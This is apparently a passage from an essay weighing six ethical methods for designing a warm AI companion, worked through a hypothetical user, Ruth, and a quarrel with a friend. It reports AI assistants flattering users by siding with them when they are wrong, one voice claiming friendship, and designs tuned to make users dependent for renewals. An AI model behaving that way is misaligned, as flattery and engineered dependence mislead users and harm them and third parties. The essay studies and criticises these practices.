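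Whether a product harms someone also depends on what we compare it with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) says that a companion harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been with no companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, an assistant could harm Ruth even though she is better off than she would be without it. The paper doesn't try to weigh one person's harm against another's benefit. The six methods below can help with that, though they differ on whose welfare counts and who has to prove what.

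### Adding up expected welfare

The simplest method is to list what might happen to each person under each design, multiply every gain or loss by its probability, add up the results and choose the design with the highest total. This method assumes that each person's well-being matters equally, a view Buchak attributes to the economist John Harsanyi in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*.

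The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues provides some numbers to try it on. Call anyone who came to want the AI more while liking it less a "case". Relationship-seeking models produced one extra case per 23 people compared with relationship-avoiding ones, or one per 11 when the first were used for personal talks and the second for political ones. So among 10,000 users we would expect:

- 10,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 435 extra cases on the first comparison;
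- 10,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 909 extra cases on the second.

On the benefit side, people's mood after each chat was about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking models. Over 20 chats each, 10,000 people would gain 10,000 × 20 × 2.5 = 500,000 points. To compare this with a harm that lasts for days, we need to know how long the better mood lasts, which the trial didn't measure. If it lasts an hour, they would gain 500,000 point-hours, where a point-hour is one point of better mood for one hour.

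Kirk and colleagues didn't put a value on a case, so the harms in this table are invented. A day means 16 waking hours.

| Assumed harm of one case | Loss per case (point-hours) | Total loss, 435 cases | Total loss, 909 cases | Larger than the gain of 500,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten points sadder for an hour on each of four Fridays | 40 | 17,400 | 36,360 | No |
| Ten points lower for five days | 800 | 348,000 | 727,200 | Only with 909 cases |
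| Ten points lower for 30 days | 4,800 | 2,088,000 | 4,363,200 | Yes |

Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends almost entirely on the first column. With 435 cases, gain and loss are equal if the loss per case is about 1,150 point-hours, equivalent to a ten-point drop for roughly a week. With 909 cases, they are equal at 550 point-hours per case, or the same drop for about three and a half days. If the better mood lasted only ten minutes, both thresholds would fall to a sixth of these values.

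A case could still be harmful even though the trial found no loss of emotional health from relationship-seeking models over the month. If 435 people in 10,000 each became ten points unhappier, the average would fall by less than half a point, which the trial could easily have missed.

The choice of a relationship-avoiding model as the comparison matters just as much. The published figures imply that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking models showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones. If the comparison were with having no chatbot, the count would be around 2,500 in 10,000 instead of 435, because people can't grow to want a chatbot they don't have. The mood gain would also be different, but nobody measured it against having no chatbot.

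The relationship-avoiding models weren't a neutral baseline either. At the coldest setting, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. A company deciding whether to make an ordinary assistant slightly warmer would need to compare the ordinary version with the warmer one, and neither ratio is based on that comparison.

Another problem with the figure of 909 is that its baseline differs from that of the 2.5-point gain in mood. The researchers recorded mood only around the personal conversations, so the gain compares warm personal conversations with cold ones. The 909 cases come from a comparison with cold political conversations.

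Better data could fix these problems, but many people would still object to the method because it lets a slight improvement in mood for thousands of people outweigh serious harm to a few hundred.

### Giving extra weight to the worst off

One response is to give some people's welfare more weight. According to Buchak, the philosopher John Rawls held that only the well-being of the worst off matters in evaluating how a society distributes well-being. Buchak defends a position between Rawls's and Harsanyi's, in which everyone counts but the relatively worse off count more.

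In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel draws on Rawls to argue that AI systems that help to shape society's main institutions must promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to how they affect the worst off. In a related study by Google DeepMind (2023), members of the public were more likely to choose an AI that helped the most disadvantaged when they reasoned from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know what position they would occupy. The finding doesn't prove that their choice was right. Neither source is about comforting chatbots, so applying the method to Ruth's assistant goes further than they do.

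Counting losses more heavily than gains can reverse the verdict on a design choice. In the middle row of the table, 435 people lose a total of 348,000 point-hours, which is less than the gain. If each point they lost counted three times, the loss would be 1,044,000, about twice the gain.

But this assumes that the people who become dependent are also the worst off. The method gives extra weight to people whose lives are going badly overall, whether the product helps or harms them. A housebound user with nobody to talk to may get more relief from a warm assistant than anyone else. A company that gave that user priority might make its assistant warmer, even if this kept some better-off people up too late. That user might also be the most likely to become dependent, in which case the company can't tell which design the method favors until someone studies isolated people separately.

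Rawls's version also has an extreme consequence. If only the worst off count, a tiny improvement for them justifies any loss to everyone else, as long as nobody ends up worse off than they are. Buchak's version avoids this, but somebody has to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Unlike the previous two methods, the doctrine of double effect takes into account why the company chose the design. Under this doctrine, someone may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. In a standard example, one pilot bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, and another kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The doctrine can permit the first bombing but not the second.

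The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four traditional conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person doing it permits the bad effect but doesn't want it, and would avoid it if they could get the good effect some other way.
3. The good effect doesn't come about through the bad one.
4. The good is large enough to make up for the harm.

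It adds that anyone relying on the doctrine should try to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives. For example, a doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by calling the death a side effect.

Two companies could sell Ruth the same warm assistant for different reasons. The first wants to comfort people and knows that some of them will become dependent. Its design may be permissible if the comfort does enough good and no safer design would do as well. The second has found that people who feel unable to cope alone renew their subscriptions, so it adjusts the assistant to make them feel that way. Its design fails the third condition no matter how many users sleep better, because it uses the harm as a means.

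A real company would probably say that it only wants people to come back, and that dependence is a regrettable side effect. It is hard to separate a harm from a means that almost amounts to the same thing, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine depends instead on whether the company deliberately involves people in something that serves its purpose, and whether the harm comes from that involvement. Ruth's case meets both conditions if the company wants her nightly visits and the visits harm her, even if nobody wanted her harmed. Quinn would not automatically forbid the design, but would require a larger benefit to justify it.

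In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expressed the doctrine in formal logic so that autonomous machines could apply it to dilemmas. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey, describes a similar system by Berreby and colleagues. Both systems deal with choices made by a machine, so applying the doctrine to a company's choice of tone would extend it beyond this work.

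The usual objection, also covered in the survey, is that the doctrine allows bad outcomes as long as nobody intends them. The fourth condition and the duty to minimise harm partly answer this, but applying them means going back to adding up benefits and looking for safer designs. Intentions are also hard to judge fairly. In experiments by Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to call a result intentional when they disapproved of it. So someone who already dislikes companion apps may be more likely than an admirer to conclude from the same design that the company meant to make people dependent.

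### Precaution and the burden of proof

Companies have to decide whether to release a feature before anyone knows how much harm a case of dependence causes. A precautionary approach requires the developer to show that the feature is safe enough, rather than requiring critics to prove it is dangerous. In the calculation above, the company would have to show that a case causes less than 1,150 point-hours of harm before it could release the feature.

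The philosopher Evan Selinger applies this approach to human-like AI in *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, published on the Blog of the APA. Selinger wants AI systems to have only the human-like qualities their main job requires. In Selinger's view, ChatGPT shouldn't be so robotic that it puts people off, but it shouldn't claim to be anyone's friend. When Selinger asked one of its voices whether they were friends, it answered, "Of course we are!" Selinger thinks developers who want to add more human-like features should have to explain why each one is beneficial and won't create undue risks.

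Selinger considers the reply that people already enjoy being moved by fictional characters. A film has a fixed script and a clear ending, and viewers know roughly what they have agreed to. A chatbot adapts to what the user tells it and may serve motives the user can't see, and the conversation never has to end. These are good reasons to treat chatbots differently from films, but they don't show that a warm chatbot does more harm than good.

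Withholding a feature as a precaution can also harm people. Someone who has a panic attack at one in the morning gets no help from a feature that a company is holding back until it has better evidence. That evidence may also be impossible to collect until people have used the feature for months. The company could instead release the feature first in a trial, compare it with a plain version, and set a date for deciding whether to keep it.

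It is also unclear what counts as an assistant's main job. Warmth is a small extra in a program that checks spreadsheets, but it is most of what a companion app sells. Under Selinger's rule, a company could justify almost any human-like feature by describing its product as a companion.

### The least harmful design that keeps the benefit

A company might not need to trade benefit against harm if it can find a design that keeps the benefit and reduces the harm. The doctrine of double effect requires looking for one, because it includes a duty to consider alternatives. Knox and colleagues' comparison with a more responsible design requires the same search.

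Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that all chatbots could be less human-like by default without necessarily becoming less useful. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) gives more specific rules. An assistant should acknowledge a feeling before giving advice, and calm strong emotions rather than echo them. It should also avoid unlimited reassurance, prefer accuracy to agreement, separate feelings from facts, and never present itself as the only one who understands the user.

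For a quarrel like Ruth's, a designer could keep the friendly tone and remove the unearned approval, since only the approval did harm in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. They had GPT-4o rewrite each piece of advice in a close friend's tone without changing its content, which shows that tone and approval can be separated. In an exploratory analysis, they also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Having the assistant mention Ruth's friend and consider the friend's perspective would be an easy change to try.

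The same part of a design may sometimes cause both benefit and harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the AI most engaging at about the setting that made them most attached to it. If feeling attached is part of what people enjoy, no design will remove all of the attachment and keep all of the enjoyment. Companies can also call a design the least harmful after testing only two. The method works best when someone outside the company can propose alternatives and see the results.

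Designers can also look for less harmful ways for relationships with AI companions to end. Knox and colleagues point out that these relationships have no natural endpoint, and describe users who feel guilty about deleting their companions. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, died if neglected, which distressed some children. But some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, which gave the child a happier reason to stop playing.

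### What the user would endorse

The last method relies on the user's considered judgement rather than an impulse at one in the morning. The test is whether Ruth would approve of the whole arrangement if she understood its effects and had time to think, and whether she would still approve later. Askell and Carlsmith use a similar test for reliance on Claude. Knox and colleagues, like Frankfurt, separate what people want now from what they want to want, and give the example of offering a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit.

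A company could ask Ruth whether she approves before she starts, after a month, and again after a week without the assistant. The last answer is especially useful because she would no longer be using the assistant habitually. If she approved all three times, outsiders would have little reason to object on her behalf. If her answers differed, someone would have to decide which one counted, and the method has no rule for that.

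Reflection can also fail. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that some of these harms go unnoticed because nobody experiences long-lasting comfort as a loss. It describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which even a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic AI could spiral into false beliefs. Warning the user didn't remove the danger. A real person who has heard only agreement for three months may think carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

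Endorsement also leaves out Ruth's friend, who might lose the deposit and the friendship even if Ruth sincerely endorses every evening she has spent with the assistant. *Affective AI Safety* points out that such people never used the system and can't challenge its influence.

### The quarrel, feature by feature

Ruth's assistant has five features that relieve stress but might also do harm. The table gives the verdict that each method most plausibly supports. None of the sources discusses her case, and better evidence could change several entries.

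| Feature | Expected welfare | Worst off | Double effect | Precaution | Least harmful design | Endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm wording | Probably keep | Keep | Keep if the aim is to comfort her | Keep a friendly minimum | Keep, but claim no feelings | Keep |
| Agreement | Drop when she is wrong | Drop when she is wrong | Drop when she is wrong | Drop | Replace with sympathy and the friend's side | Probably drop |
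| Memory | Unclear | Keep for people who struggle to explain themselves | Keep unless the aim is to make leaving hard | Off until justified | Keep, with both sides recorded and easy deletion | Let her decide, and ask again |
| Drafted messages | Depends on whether people send them | Keep | Keep | Little objection | Ask for her first line, then help | Keep while she still means to send one |
| Constant availability | Unclear for Ruth | Keep | Keep unless the aim is to draw her back | Justify | Keep, but let conversations end | Keep, with limits she sets |

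The methods give the most similar results when the design choice is to agree with the user. When Ruth is wrong, taking her side makes her feel better for an evening but makes her less likely to apologise, and part of the harm falls on her friend. If the company uses agreement to bring her back, the design fails the double effect test because of its purpose. If the agreement is an accident of training, the design still fails, because a warm reply that mentioned the deposit would do less harm. An isolated user needs an honest reply even more, since there may be nobody else to give one.

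Endorsement is the least conclusive measure here. People rated approving advice more highly in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and Ruth might say she wanted a loyal supporter. But she might change her mind if she learned that the assistant would have told her friend the same thing.

Warm wording causes little disagreement as long as the assistant doesn't pretend to have feelings. "That sounds painful" passes all six tests, but "I've missed you" fails both the precautionary test and the search for a less harmful design, because an assistant can do its job without saying it. A company would also have to check that training the assistant to sound warm hadn't made it less accurate, as happened in some experiments.

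The methods give different answers about memory. The four-week trial found that memory had little effect on attachment or health, so there is hardly any benefit or harm to add up. A precautionary approach would leave memory off, because a month of short chats can't show that a year of confiding is safe. But people who find it exhausting to explain themselves would then have to do it again every evening. The least harmful design might keep the notes but change what they include, for example by recording that Ruth cancelled the holiday as well as what her friend said.

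Drafted messages look harmless under most of the methods, and Selinger's version of precaution hardly applies because drafting isn't a way of seeming human. But a sum of expected welfare has to include what happens afterwards, and Ruth hasn't sent any of her drafts. An eleventh draft probably does her more harm than good, while for someone whose disability makes writing difficult, a draft might save a friendship. Asking Ruth for a first line before offering a draft would give her some practice, though the company would have to let people who couldn't manage this skip it.

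The conflict is sharpest over constant availability. Favouring the worst off would mean keeping the assistant available all night for people who have nobody else. Ruth has a sister and a friend, and might do better if it closed at one in the morning. Under double effect, the company may keep it open for the first group, knowing that this will keep Ruth up, but may not message her at midnight because she tends to reply. Under endorsement, she could choose a closing time. This would protect her if she set one, without restricting isolated users, but the people who most need a limit may be the least likely to ask for it.
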